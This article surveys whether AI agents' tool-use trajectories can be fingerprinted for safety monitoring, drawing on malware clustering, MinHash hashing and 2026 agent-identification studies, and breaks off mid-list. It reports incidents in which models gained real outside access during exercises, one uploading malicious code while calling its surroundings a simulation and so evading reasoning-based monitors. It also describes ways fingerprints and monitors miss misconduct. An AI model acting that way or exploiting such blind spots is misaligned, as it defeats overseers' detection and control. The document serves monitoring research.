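# Whether the tool-use trajectories of AI agents can be fingerprinted reliably for safety monitoring

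## What a fingerprint of an agent's actions is and what a monitor needs from it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer system and reading the results. Each action is a tool call, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database, made through an interface that returns a result. The software around the model, which supplies tools and instructions and runs the loop of calls and results, is called the scaffold (often "harness"). *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, and this also applies to monitoring.

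A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results during one task. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a web service keeps timing out. The agent might make eight calls:

1. list a directory
2. open a ticket
3. read a log
4. read a configuration file
5. query a database
6. edit the configuration
7. run tests
8. post a summary

The real record holds far more than these eight lines, including times, file paths, the text of the query and the rows that came back. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes the model's written reasoning, so each step consists of a thought, an action and an observation. A fingerprint of actions leaves out the thoughts, and there is some reason to prefer that. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises.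 In the incident that worried the company most, a model used tool calls to upload malicious code to a public software repository. New monitors that rely on the model's reasoning would have missed the upload, because the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation in that reasoning.

A fingerprint is a short summary of a trajectory, made to be compared with stored summaries. If fingerprinting works, a monitor (a person or program that watches agents for misconduct) can keep the fingerprints of past incidents and check each new trajectory's fingerprint against them.

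### Four summaries of the same eight calls

The strictest summary is a cryptographic hash, which turns the whole log into a short string. Any change to the log, however small, gives an unrelated string. Since the log contains timestamps, a second run will not match the first even if the agent makes the same eight calls with the same arguments.

*Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), a terminology guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes a way to compare objects that gives a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead of the yes or no of a cryptographic hash. The designer first chooses features, the basic units of comparison, each of which either matches or does not. A program then collects the features of each object, usually compresses them into a digest, and scores two digests by how many features they share. A similarity hash is a short digest of this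 kind that comes out alike for similar inputs.

The simplest features for an agent are the actions themselves. The example becomes a set of eight items without order or counts, so an agent that queries the database once has the same fingerprint as one that queries it four thousand times.

An n-gram, a run of n consecutive actions used as one feature, keeps some of the order. With n = 2, the example gives seven pairs, from "list a directory, open a ticket" to "run tests, post a summary"; with n = 3, it gives six triples. *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning* (Rieck, Trinius and colleagues, 2011) used n-grams of this sort on logs of malicious programs. Its toy case is a log that alternates between two instructions, A B A B. Of the possible pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, only AB and BA occur, so the vector is (0, 1, 1, 0). The vector records whether each pair occurs, but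 not that AB occurs twice.

The last option is an embedding, a list of numbers by which a trained model represents a text or a trajectory. Texts that the model treats as similar have lists that are close together. For example, the embeddings for reading a log with a file tool and printing its last lines with a shell command may be close together, even though the tool names differ. The drawback is that it is hard to identify which part of the trajectory produced a match. An analyst can do this with n-grams, which Rieck and colleagues count as an advantage of their method.

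For sets of actions or n-grams the usual score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of features two sets share divided by the number of features in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a second run skips the database query and is otherwise the same. The two sets of actions share seven items out of eight, so J = 7/8 = 0.875. Comparing pairs of actions gives a lower score. The skip removes two pairs (read the configuration, query; query, edit) and creates a new one (read the configuration, edit). The runs then share five pairs out of eight, so J = 5/8 = 0.625. In *Scalable, Behavior-Based Malware Clustering*, Bayer, Milani Comparetti and colleagues (2009) treated two malicious programs as similar above a threshold of 0.7. They tuned that threshold on malware, so it can't be assumed to suit agents, but if a monitor used it here, the two runs would match by their actions but not by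 their pairs.

Trajectory length causes a separate problem. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish resemblance, where two objects of similar size have much in common, from containment, where a large object has a small one inside it. If all seven pairs from the example appear in a session with 140 distinct pairs, the Jaccard similarity is only 7/140, or 0.05. A containment score, which ignores the unmatched features of the larger object, would be 1. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a monitor that compares whole trajectories could easily overlook a short piece of misconduct inside a long one.

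Someone also has to decide what counts as one action. *TrajMark* (2026), a paper on marking the trajectories of coding agents, sorts the agents' actions into five families: explore, search, locate, critical and terminal. Reading any file is "locate", while editing and running tests are both "critical". With these families, steps 3 and 4 of the example become the same symbol, and so do steps 6 and 7.

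### Four jobs for a fingerprint

The most obvious use of a fingerprint is **finding repeats of a known incident**. Anthropic has had to do this, though using other methods. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that the search had not covered. The company then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

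That scale shows why a monitor needs three separate measures of error. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, recall is the share of true cases caught, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated items that the method wrongly declares a match. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs. A fingerprint that recognised all seven but had a false positive rate of one in a thousand would raise about 481,000 false alerts over 481 million transcripts. Its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be about one in 69,000.

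**Grouping incidents** starts without any stored cases. The monitor must sort trajectories so that those showing the same kind of behaviour, a behavioural family, end up in the same cluster. Precision and recall have a second meaning here. Precision measures how far each cluster holds only one family, and recall measures how far each family stays in one cluster. Suppose there are ten incidents, of which six are thefts of credentials and four are deletions of logs. If a program splits the thefts into groups of four and two and keeps the deletions together, precision is 1, since no cluster is mixed, and recall is (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8. One measure alone is not enough because, as Bayer and colleagues point out, a program gets perfect precision by giving every sample its own cluster and perfect recall by putting all of them into one. Many authors therefore report the F-measure (or F1), which combines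 the two as 2PR/(P + R).

Most of the recent work on agents tries to **tell which model is acting**. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) aims to let a defender infer the model and the scaffold behind a cyberattack from the traces it leaves on the target. It assumes that an agent's behaviour is partly random and partly due to the model's parameters and the scaffold. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) uses "fingerprint" to mean a feature that distinguishes one agent from others and stays consistent over time. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) uses it to mean a repeatable pattern of behaviour that selected inputs bring out. Both definitions describe an agent across many trajectories, whereas a monitor looking for a repeated incident needs a summary of a single trajectory.

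A fingerprint meant to identify the model should keep the agent's habits and discard the task, whereas one meant to find a second case of credential theft, possibly by another model in another scaffold, should do nearly the opposite. Because it relies on habits, a method could name the model correctly every time but miss the same misconduct when a different model commits it.

A monitor's remaining job is **flagging the unfamiliar**, or picking out a trajectory that resembles nothing on file. It can rely only on distance from the stored cases, so the region around them has to be tight enough that unfamiliar trajectories fall outside it. Liu and colleagues' anomaly detection is a slightly different task. They train a model on labelled examples of three kinds of fault (failed tasks, wasted steps, and carrying on when the agent should have stopped), whereas a new kind of misconduct would have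 no label. Half of their test data is also anomalous.

Two experiments in *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) bear on whether success at one of these jobs carries over to another. The researchers recorded the clicks, scrolls and timing of 14 models as they browsed websites. In a closed-set test, where every model had appeared in training, their classifier identified Seed-2.0-Lite with an F1 of 96.1% on a set of question-answering tasks, the highest score in the test. In an open-set test, they left each model out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier separated its traces, as unknown, from those of the known models. A score of 0.5 is chance. Seed-2.0-Lite scored 0.47 on the same tasks and 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of shopping tasks. GPT-5.4, which came third in the closed-set test, did best in the open-set test with 0.84. Apparently a model can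 be easy to identify when the classifier has trained on its traces, yet look like one of the known models when it has not.

Rieck and colleagues had faced the same tension in classifying malware. Their method assigns a program to a known class if it lies within a certain radius of a stored example, and otherwise rejects it as unknown. A wider radius recognises more variants of the known classes but also wrongly accepts more programs that belong to none of them. An older classifier, trained on half of 24 malware classes, reached an F-measure of 0.807 on those classes but only 0.548 on rejecting programs from the other half. Their own method, with a well-chosen radius, scored above 0.96 on both. One method can therefore do both jobs well, at least for malware, but a good score on one job is not evidence of a good score on the other.

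### Stability and separation

Whatever it is used for, a fingerprint has to stay the same under changes that don't matter and differ when the agent's behavior differs. These requirements conflict because the details that make a fingerprint unstable are often the ones that distinguish one kind of behavior from another.

Bayer and colleagues illustrate why a fingerprint needs to be stable with two programs that read the same 256 bytes of a file, one in a single call and the other in 256 one-byte calls. The programs behave the same way, but their raw logs look nothing alike. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems with agents, where the same task can produce different tool orders, repeated calls and diverging branches. *AgentTrails*, their paper, therefore converts logs into graphs that show which call used which result.

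Two runs can make the same eight calls as the example, in the same order, but with different arguments. In one, the agent queries the database for slow requests and raises a timeout in the configuration. In the other, it copies out the customer table and switches off the audit log. A fingerprint based only on tool names is the same for both runs, whether it uses actions or n-grams. Adding the full arguments separates them, but it also separates two harmless repairs that involve different file names and ticket numbers.

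Rieck and colleagues arranged each logged malware instruction in levels of detail. The first level holds only the type of operation, such as "move file". The second adds directories and file extensions, the third adds file names, and the noisiest details come last. An analyst cuts the record off at the level that suits the purpose. One could arrange tool calls the same way, although it is an inference that the stable part of an agent's arguments is also the part that reveals misconduct. In an audit log, the revealing detail may be one changed word in a long file. Breitinger and colleagues warn that in file matching, a remote-login program with a hidden back door closely resembles the ordinary one, and the warning seems to apply here. They conclude that approximate matching is useful for lists of known bad items but much less useful for clearing items as safe.

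The threshold also depends on the purpose. Bayer and colleagues describe one analyst who sets it low to get a rough division into worms, bots and diallers, and another who sets it high to split a single family into variants.

### Why malware is the nearest precedent, and where it differs

Agent monitors are beginning to face a problem that security companies have long had: thousands of new samples a day, many of them variants of samples already on file, and too few people to read the reports. Security companies responded by running each program in a sandbox, a closed environment that records what the program does, and grouping the records. Bayer and colleagues ran programs in an emulated computer and logged their system calls, which are requests to the operating system and correspond fairly well to an agent's tool calls. They then rewrote the log as a behavioural profile, a list of general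 operations on objects such as files, without the incidental detail.

The analogy with malware fails because an agent's run is harder to reproduce. A malware sample is a fixed file, so an analyst who doubts the first record can run it again, on another date or with closer logging. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, scaffold, instructions and surroundings, and each word is chosen partly by chance, so a second run from the same starting point may differ. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise behind its most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Another model had stopped its attack in the original incident once it realised that the target was real, but it mostly continued when Anthropic reran it from points partway through. A recorded trajectory is therefore one of many that could have occurred, and often the only one a monitor will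 get.

Another difference is that malware laboratories mostly receive files that somebody already found suspicious, whereas an agent monitor checks ordinary work in which misconduct is rare. An error rate that is acceptable in a laboratory may therefore produce too many false alerts for the monitor to be useful. For both reasons, applying a malware result to agents is an inference, and it is weakest where the result depends on rerunning the sample.

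There are three views on how useful fingerprints are for monitoring. The first is that they work, because analysts have sorted malware by behaviour with good accuracy and agents also have recognisable habits. The second is that behaviour varies too much from run to run for any short summary to be both stable and discriminating. The third is that fingerprints are good for grouping similar alerts for a reviewer but should not be used to judge whether a trajectory is harmful.

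## The case for fingerprints from malware sorted by behaviour

The best evidence that a short summary of behaviour can be both stable and discriminating comes from a system that Bayer and colleagues built in 2009. They ran thousands of malicious programs and sorted the records of their behaviour into groups that almost matched the families assigned by antivirus products and a human check. They compared the records using plain Jaccard similarity and put most of their ingenuity into choosing the features.

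### From a running program to a set of features

The researchers first ran each sample in the Anubis emulator and logged its system calls. Malware that can't reach a network often does very little, so they let samples download files and contact chat servers on the real internet. They diverted all other traffic to their own machine, which accepted emails without delivering them and imitated services with known weaknesses.

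Different kinds of network activity were particularly hard to distinguish, because on Windows they all pass through a single system call, with the same name whether the program is sending spam or fetching a file. The researchers therefore analysed the traffic itself and logged operations such as a web request for a certain file. Agents with a shell tool probably pose the same problem, although this is an inference. "Run a command" covers almost anything, so a useful fingerprint would have to include details of the command itself.

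The emulator also tracks how data flows between calls. It attaches a label to every byte that a system call returns, and the label follows the byte whenever the program copies it. If a program gets the date from a system call and uses it in a file name, the label appears in the argument of the call that creates the file, so the system can tell that the name will change from run to run. The emulator also labels the program's own code, which exposes a worm that sends itself over the network. It also records what the program compares with labelled data. One keylogger checked the list of programs that start with Windows against 98 names to find antivirus and firewall products, a purpose that a list of its calls alone would not show.

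This is harder to do with an agent. Wu and colleagues' graphs of calls and results come close, but a language model can summarise or rephrase a result before using it, and any label on the original text would then be lost.

The system then turns the log into a behavioural profile. It maps 130 Windows functions to 55 operations, so that two functions for starting a process both become "create". For each object, such as a file or a network connection, it stores the operations as a set, so 256 one-byte reads become one "read". The profile keeps the order of operations only where one used data from another. Bayer and colleagues accepted some loss of precision because this simplification also makes a profile harder to disguise with superfluous operations.

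Names that come from a random source, or from the Windows function for temporary files, would still make two runs look different, so the system replaces them with placeholders. Each placeholder includes a checksum of the operations on the named object, so temporary files in two profiles match only if both programs performed the same operations on them.

When Bayer and colleagues presented the work, they gave the example of a program that copies itself, one byte at a time, into a file with a temporary name. Its profile comes to seven features:

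- open the original file
- read the original file
- create the file RANDOM_1
- open a memory region for RANDOM_1
- map that region
- write to that region
- data read from the original file goes into that region

The features would be the same for a file of any length and for any temporary name.

A real sample has more than a thousand features on average. Many come from inside Windows libraries and only indirectly reflect what the malware's author intended. Before clustering, the system deletes every feature that occurs in just one sample, since such a feature can't link that sample to related ones. This also defeats the simple evasion of adding random variations, which mostly produce features that no other sample has. However, it would be a poor choice for a monitor meant to flag unfamiliar behaviour, because it deletes the most unfamiliar features.

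The number of features may matter when applying the method to agents. With a thousand features, one changed operation barely changes the Jaccard similarity, whereas skipping one query in the eight-call timeout repair example lowered the score for pairs of actions to 0.625. Short trajectories would probably give less stable scores than malware does, though this is an inference.

### Finding similar sets without comparing every pair

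The largest collection that Bayer and colleagues clustered had 75,692 samples, or about 2.86 billion pairs. They used a similarity hash called MinHash, which came from web search, to avoid most of the comparisons. Broder developed it in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* to find near-duplicates among more than 30 million web pages.

MinHash puts all possible features into a random order and records, for each set, which of its features comes first. The two timeout repairs show why this works. Between them they have eight distinct pairs of actions, five of which they share. After a random shuffle, each of the eight is equally likely to come first. If one of the five shared pairs does, both runs record the same feature and their hashes agree. If one of the other three does, only one run contains it and the hashes differ. The chance of agreement is 5/8, which is the Jaccard similarity.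 In general, for sets A and B with Jaccard similarity s:

P(hashes agree) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = s

Shuffling a huge list of features is slow, so the system gives each feature a number x and computes h(x) = (c₁x + c₂) mod P, where c₁ and c₂ are random and P is a prime larger than the number of features. The feature with the smallest result counts as the first in the shuffled order.

One hash says little about a pair, since even two sets with a similarity of 0.3 agree on it 30% of the time. Locality-sensitive hashing combines many of them. In each round the program computes k hashes for every sample and sorts the samples by the result. Two samples become a candidate pair if all k hashes agree, which happens with probability s^k. They miss each other in all of l rounds with probability (1 − s^k)^l, so:

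P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^k)^l

For a threshold of 0.7, Bayer and colleagues used k = 10 and l = 90, which gives these chances:

| Jaccard similarity s | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.999 |

A high k excludes dissimilar pairs, and a high l gives similar pairs enough chances to become candidates. With only one round, a pair with a similarity of 0.7 would have less than a 3% chance of becoming a candidate. The program then computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and drops those below the threshold, so a false candidate adds computing time but doesn't affect the clusters.

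No later step, however, recovers a missed pair. *Mining Massive Datasets*, a Stanford lecture course (Leskovec, 2025), describes such misses as the tradeoff for examining so few pairs. They do little harm in clustering, where a sample needs to be similar enough to only one member of a cluster to join it, and so usually has other chances. A monitor that compares a new trajectory with a single stored incident has only one chance, and at a similarity of exactly 0.7 it would miss about 8% of true matches. Raising l to 200 would reduce that to about 0.3%, but a pair with a similarity of 0.5 would then become a candidate 18% of the time.

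If a sample can join a cluster by resembling any one member, the cluster can grow into a chain whose ends have little in common. Broder points out that consecutive versions of a paper may be roughly the same while version 100 is far from version 1.

### How well the clusters matched known families

Bayer and colleagues scanned 14,212 samples with six antivirus products, kept the 2,658 for which a majority named the same family, and corrected mistakes by hand, which gave 84 reference families. Their system produced 87 clusters, with a precision of 0.984 and a recall of 0.930. They had chosen the threshold of 0.7 in earlier trials on fewer than a hundred programs, so it was not fitted to this test, and values from 0.6 to 0.9 also gave good results.

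These numbers are very good, but two features of the test inflate them. The test left out more than four in five of the original samples, and the ones that antivirus products can't agree on are probably harder to sort. Of the samples that remained, three quarters belonged to two clusters of a single worm, Allaple (1,289 and 717 samples). Since precision and recall weight every sample equally, a method that handled Allaple well was bound to score well overall.

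Still, Allaple was a fair test of stability. The worm re-encrypts its code each time it spreads, so each copy is a different file with the same behaviour. The system also separated two variants that the antivirus products had labelled inconsistently. Only one copied itself to a file called urdvxc.exe, and the other was more aggressive in attacking the machines it found. The reference set must have counted the variants as separate families, because otherwise the recall could not have exceeded 0.73.

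One mistaken cluster contained 25 samples from ten families, all of which had crashed. Each crash started the same Windows error reporter, so the samples shared the reporter's activity. Another mistaken cluster contained 179 samples of various programs written for the older DOS system, which Anubis couldn't run properly. This suggests that agents that run into the same obstacle, such as an expired password, could end up in one cluster even if they had been trying to do different things.

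The opposite happened with diallers, which make a modem call expensive numbers. Anubis had no modem, so the diallers never made the calls that made them malicious. The system still sorted them into their variants by how they started up and what they changed on the computer. This is useful to an antivirus company, which wants to identify the program. It would be less useful for monitoring agents if the goal is to detect whether misconduct took place.

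The whole process took 2 hours and 18 minutes on the large collection. Hashing produced 66.5 million candidate pairs, about 2.3% of all pairs, and roughly 14% of the candidates were below the threshold. Bayer and colleagues estimated that an earlier system, by Bailey and colleagues, would have needed almost six weeks for the same samples because it had to compare every pair.

### What the abstraction contributes

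The same researchers also clustered the 2,658 samples using other records of their behaviour, including the raw log of system calls and the profile from the earlier system. That profile lists only lasting changes to the computer, the names of new processes and some basic network information. The earlier system measured similarity by compression, because two similar records compress better together than two different ones. The last column shows precision multiplied by recall.

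| Record of behaviour | Similarity measure | Best threshold | Precision | Recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw system calls | Jaccard | 0.19 | 0.874 | 0.750 | 0.656 |
| Lasting changes | Jaccard | 0.63 | 0.971 | 0.825 | 0.801 |
| Lasting changes | Compression | 0.75 | 0.979 | 0.935 | 0.916 |
| Behavioural profile | Jaccard | 0.61 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.959 |
| Behavioural profile, with hashing | Jaccard | 0.60 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

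The rows for raw calls and for behavioural profiles with exact comparison use the same samples, measure and clustering method, so the gap between 0.656 and 0.959 comes only from the type of record. Recall improves much more than precision. The best threshold was about 0.6 for profiles but 0.19 for raw calls, which suggests that members of one family often shared only a small part of their raw-call features. This comparison is the main support for the claim that abstraction produces stability. Members of a family behaved alike, but incidental detail in the raw logs hid the similarity.

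The behavioural profiles remove detail, but they also add network operations, data flows and comparisons that a raw log of calls lacks, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also seems to matter which details are removed. The list of lasting changes leaves out more than the behavioural profile does, but it did worse on the same measure because some samples left an empty or nearly empty list.

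Each row also shows the method at its best threshold for these samples. At 0.7, the threshold the researchers had picked beforehand, the product for profiles was 0.915, about the same as the best result for lasting changes with compression. Profiles therefore have a large advantage over raw calls, but it is less certain that they are more accurate than the earlier system, although that system was far too slow for a large collection.

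Someone designing fingerprints for agents could copy most of these steps by giving equivalent tools the same operation name, replacing ticket numbers and temporary paths with placeholders, and dropping repeated calls. We can only infer that the gain would be as large. Dropping repeated calls may also be unsafe, because the number of database queries can matter.

### Recognising a program already on file

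A monitor looking for repeats has to match one new record against old ones. Bayer's doctoral thesis, *Large-Scale Dynamic Malware Analysis* (2009), used the same profiles for this, to save time. Anubis normally ran each sample for up to four minutes, and the sample was often another copy of familiar malware. The modified system stopped after 60 seconds, searched for the nearest stored profile, and returned the old report if the Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) was below 0.12.

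Over several days the system received 10,922 different files, and about a quarter of them matched a stored program closely enough to justify stopping them early. Bayer let them run to the end anyway to check the decisions. In most of the settings, around 90% of the matched programs were still within a distance of 0.3 of their stored counterpart at the end, so the first minute was usually a good guide to the other three.

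The limit of 0.3 came from a smaller experiment with 42 files, of which 20 were copies of four self-altering programs. A limit of 0.1 missed many of the copies, while a limit of 0.3 missed none after about 100 seconds. The limit has to be this high because runs of the same malware can easily be 0.3 apart, even in an identical set-up. Some random names are not replaced by placeholders, and differences in server load or network delay mean that one run gets further than another in the same time.

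A distance of 0.3 is a similarity of 0.7, the threshold that Bayer and colleagues chose for clustering, so two runs of one program can land at the boundary between "same" and "different". Later researchers measured this variation with many runs per sample. Agents' choices are also partly random, so their runs probably vary at least as much, though the amount can't be estimated from the malware figures.

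The thesis includes a partial remedy for comparing runs that have reached different points. If a program sleeps for 45 seconds and then creates twelve files, a check at 45 seconds may find all twelve in one run and none in another. Bayer therefore recorded when each feature first appeared. If at least 90% of the shorter profile's features also occur in the longer one, the method cuts off everything in the longer profile after the latest feature they share, then computes the distance. This raised the share of files with a match from 25% to 33.5%. A monitor meant to stop an agent partway through a task would need something similar, because it has to compare an unfinished trajectory with finished ones.

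### Short runs of instructions as an alternative

A behavioural profile keeps most object names but discards the order of operations. Rieck and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their most accurate setting, keeping the order of neighbouring instructions and discarding all the arguments, including names.

They tried n-grams of one to four instructions and settled on pairs. Broder had described the compromise involved: longer n-grams are more sensitive to order, but a single changed item alters up to n of them. The program scales each report's vector of pairs to length 1 so that long and short reports can be compared. The distance between two reports runs from 0, when they contain the same pairs, to √2, when they share none. For reports with a and b distinct pairs, of which c are shared, it works out as:

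d = √(2 − 2c/√(ab))

The two timeout repairs have seven and six pairs and share five, so d is about 0.68. Clustering malware worked well with any cut-off between 0.6 and 1.1, and most cut-offs in that range would have put the two repairs in the same cluster.

To save time, the program picks out prototypes, which are typical reports that stand in for many similar ones. It starts with any report and keeps adding the one farthest from the prototypes chosen so far, until every report is close to some prototype. With instruction names alone, 2.9% of the reports were enough to serve as prototypes. The program then clusters the prototypes and assigns every other report to the cluster of its nearest prototype. It merges two clusters only if their most distant members are close enough, which prevents the chains that can form in the other system. Another advantage, according to Rieck and colleagues,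 is that an analyst can read a prototype, whereas a set of hashes gives almost no insight into why samples belong together.

Their test set had 3,133 reports from 24 classes. They too relied on the majority verdict of six antivirus products, but they left out classes with fewer than 20 samples and capped each class at 300, so no worm could dominate the score as Allaple had. The F-measure was 0.950 with instruction names alone and 0.936 with directories and file extensions added. The method of Bayer and colleagues reached 0.881 on the same malware, though its precision and recall on its own test set correspond to an F-measure of 0.956.

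That drop may partly reflect the more balanced test, but the comparison isn't exact. The Vienna team ran the samples in its own emulator six weeks after the others did, and malware that depends on a remote server can change its behaviour in that time. Rieck and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt it explains their better scores on five of the 24 classes.

Bare instruction names worked well, so the names of calls evidently carry plenty of information about a program's family. Raw system calls probably did poorly because of arguments that change on every run. Both systems remove these arguments, though in different ways, and the success of two such different designs supports abstraction better than either result alone.

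Rieck and colleagues then tested their method under working conditions, on 33,698 reports that an antivirus company had collected over seven days. Each day the program compared new reports with the stored prototypes, then clustered the rest. In total, 22,472 reports matched a known cluster, 7,617 formed new ones, and 3,609 remained unsorted. Processing the week's reports this way took 25 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for clustering them all from scratch, and produced almost identical clusters.

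Some of the clusters did not match the antivirus labels. Programs labelled Basun all tried to contact the same server, but the method put them in three large clusters because some failed to connect, some fetched Windows updates and some went on to malicious websites. Another of the ten largest clusters had no antivirus label because its members were harmless self-extracting archives. The method was right to group them, since it measures only whether programs behave alike.

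An agent monitor could work through each day's trajectories in the same way, matching most of them to known clusters and leaving people to look at the new ones. However, it would need a lower minimum cluster size. The program holds back any group with fewer than ten members until more examples arrive, which is sensible for malware because variants come in large numbers. Anthropic's four incidents comprised only seven runs, so they would not have formed a cluster even if all seven had looked alike.

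## The case for fingerprints from agents identified by their actions

Malware researchers could check their clusters against families that antivirus companies had already named. Such labels are scarce for agent misconduct, so most 2026 studies instead label each trajectory with the model that produced it, which is already known. If a classifier can identify the model from the actions alone, the actions must contain some stable pattern, but this doesn't establish whether that pattern also reveals misconduct.

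### Habits of coding agents

Oderinwale compared ten coding agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Seven ran in the same scaffold, SWE-agent, and the other three each had their own. For most agents, the comparison used roughly 300 trajectories from public archives.

The method starts from basic actions such as "read file", "edit" and "run test", and combines them into longer units with byte-pair encoding, a technique that language-model developers use to build a vocabulary of word fragments. A program counts every adjacent pair of actions in all the trajectories, replaces the most frequent pair with a single new symbol, and counts again. If "edit" followed by "run test" is the most frequent pair, it becomes one symbol, and steps 6 and 7 of the timeout repair become a single step. If "read file" often comes just before that symbol, a later round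 merges all three. Unlike n-grams of a fixed length, the resulting units vary in length, because common routines merge into long symbols while rare actions stay as they are.

Oderinwale stopped at 192 symbols, the vocabulary size that scored highest (0.644) on the V-measure, a clustering score from 0 to 1 that resembles the F-measure. The clusters were trajectories grouped by agent, so the vocabulary was chosen for how well it tells agents apart. A vocabulary for telling kinds of misconduct apart might look quite different.

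Each agent then has a list of frequencies, one for each symbol, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two such lists differ:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its work over many routines and zero when it uses only one. The divergence is 0 for two agents with identical frequencies and 1 for two that have no routine in common. Suppose the vocabulary had two entries, "edit, then test" and "edit, then submit", and one agent used the first 80% of the time while another used it 20% of the time. Each agent has an entropy of 0.72. Averaging their frequencies gives an even split, which has an entropy of 1, so the divergence is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

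A simple classifier trained on these signatures identified the correct agent for 85.7% of unseen trajectories. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time, which is one in nine, although the paper lists ten agents. The classifier might have learned to recognise the tasks rather than the agents, so Oderinwale divided the tasks into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy changed by only 0.7 percentage points.

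Some of the habits are easy to see. For example, 60% of Claude 4's transitions are from one file read to another. The DARS scaffold with DeepSeek-R1 goes straight from searching the repository to creating a file about 32 times as often as the baseline.

There are two reasons to discount the headline figure a little. First, the classifier recognised the most rigid scaffolds almost perfectly, so part of its success came from the software around the model. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a scaffold, were the hardest agents to tell apart, with F1 scores of only 0.20 to 0.30. Second, the models are old as of December 2026. The newest is Claude 4, from 2025, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Oderinwale found that models from similar periods behave most alike, so a test on a dozen current models could well be harder.

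The divergences are more informative than the accuracy. A model trained on Claude 3.7's trajectories diverged from its teacher by 0.250. Models from different generations of the same family diverged by 0.518, and the same model in two scaffolds diverged by 0.533. Changing the scaffold altered behaviour about as much as changing the model's generation. However, only Claude 3.5 appears in two scaffolds, and one of them, Agentless, runs a nearly fixed routine of 13 steps. Two less rigid scaffolds might differ less.

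### What happens when the task or the scaffold changes

Holding out tasks from SWE-bench is a fairly mild test, because the tasks are all much alike. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried a bigger change. They had 14 models work through two sets of questions on Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon, then reduced each browsing session to 41 numbers, such as the count of clicks, the spread of click positions and the average pause between actions.

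When the classifier was trained and tested on the same set of tasks, its average F1 over the 14 models was between 72.6% and 79.4%, against about 7% for guessing. The lowest score for any model on any set was 45.4%. When it was trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on the other, the average dropped to 41.1% in one direction and 49.8% in the other. When it was trained on one of the two websites and tested on the other, the average was below 30%. Training on both Wikipedia sets raised the average back to around 80%. So Oderinwale's use of held-out tasks rules out memorisation of the tasks as an explanation, but it doesn't show that a fingerprint still identifies a model on a different kind of task.

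The scaffold mattered even more. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models in a second browsing scaffold, which gave them the text of each page as well as a screenshot:

| Training and test data | F1, averaged over six models |
|---|---|
| Same scaffold | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| Different scaffolds | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Training on both scaffolds, test on either | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Guessing | 0.17 |

Neither scaffold was a script, so rigid routines like those of Agentless can't fully explain a scaffold's effect. A company that monitors its own agents knows which scaffold each one uses and can keep separate references for each. A defender examining an intruder's traces usually doesn't know which scaffold the intruder used.

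*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks and finds a stable structure in behaviour that belongs to the model after controlling for task and scaffold. But a monitor looking at one trajectory can't average away the other influences the way a researcher with that many trajectories can.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that timing features were the most informative in ordinary sessions. These include how long the agent waits before its first action, how long it pauses between clicks, and how much those pauses vary. When the researchers added random delays between actions, the existing classifier's accuracy fell sharply. A classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the lost accuracy by relying more on features such as click positions and the share of clicks that land on links. In a separate test with three models,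 action features without any timing still gave an F1 of 0.70 to 0.73 when the software serving the models changed between training and test, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

Fingerprints based on actions are more robust than those based on timing, but a change of instructions can disrupt them too. With four models on one set of shopping tasks, a prompt that prescribed a browsing procedure cut the classifier's F1 from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining again restored it, this time to 0.955. The study concerns websites that try to identify their visitors, which can retrain easily because new sessions keep arriving. Retraining would probably help less with a rare incident, because a monitor that has stored the fingerprint of one credential theft has no examples of that theft under the new prompt to retrain on.

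The classifier also performed worse with fewer events. Its average F1 was 0.27 after ten browser events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. Clicks and keystrokes are smaller units than most tool calls, so these scores don't apply directly to tool-use trajectories, but a short piece of misconduct may contain too few actions to identify the agent reliably.

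Most models scored above 0.60 in the open-set test, where 0.5 is chance. A website could use that signal as a hint to collect more data, but the signal would be a poor alarm for unfamiliar agents.

### Probing an agent instead of watching it

Three other methods get higher scores by choosing what the agent has to do. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* presents a system called LIDAR, which gives a coding agent three small repair jobs, each in two versions:

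- **Verify.** The agent fixes a function that mishandles blank text. In the second version the prompt also tells it to run the tests before finishing.
- **Recover.** The agent has to run the tests first and then fix a bug. In the second version the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- **Resolve.** The agent rewrites a function so that usernames become lower case. In the second version an outdated test demands that capitals stay.

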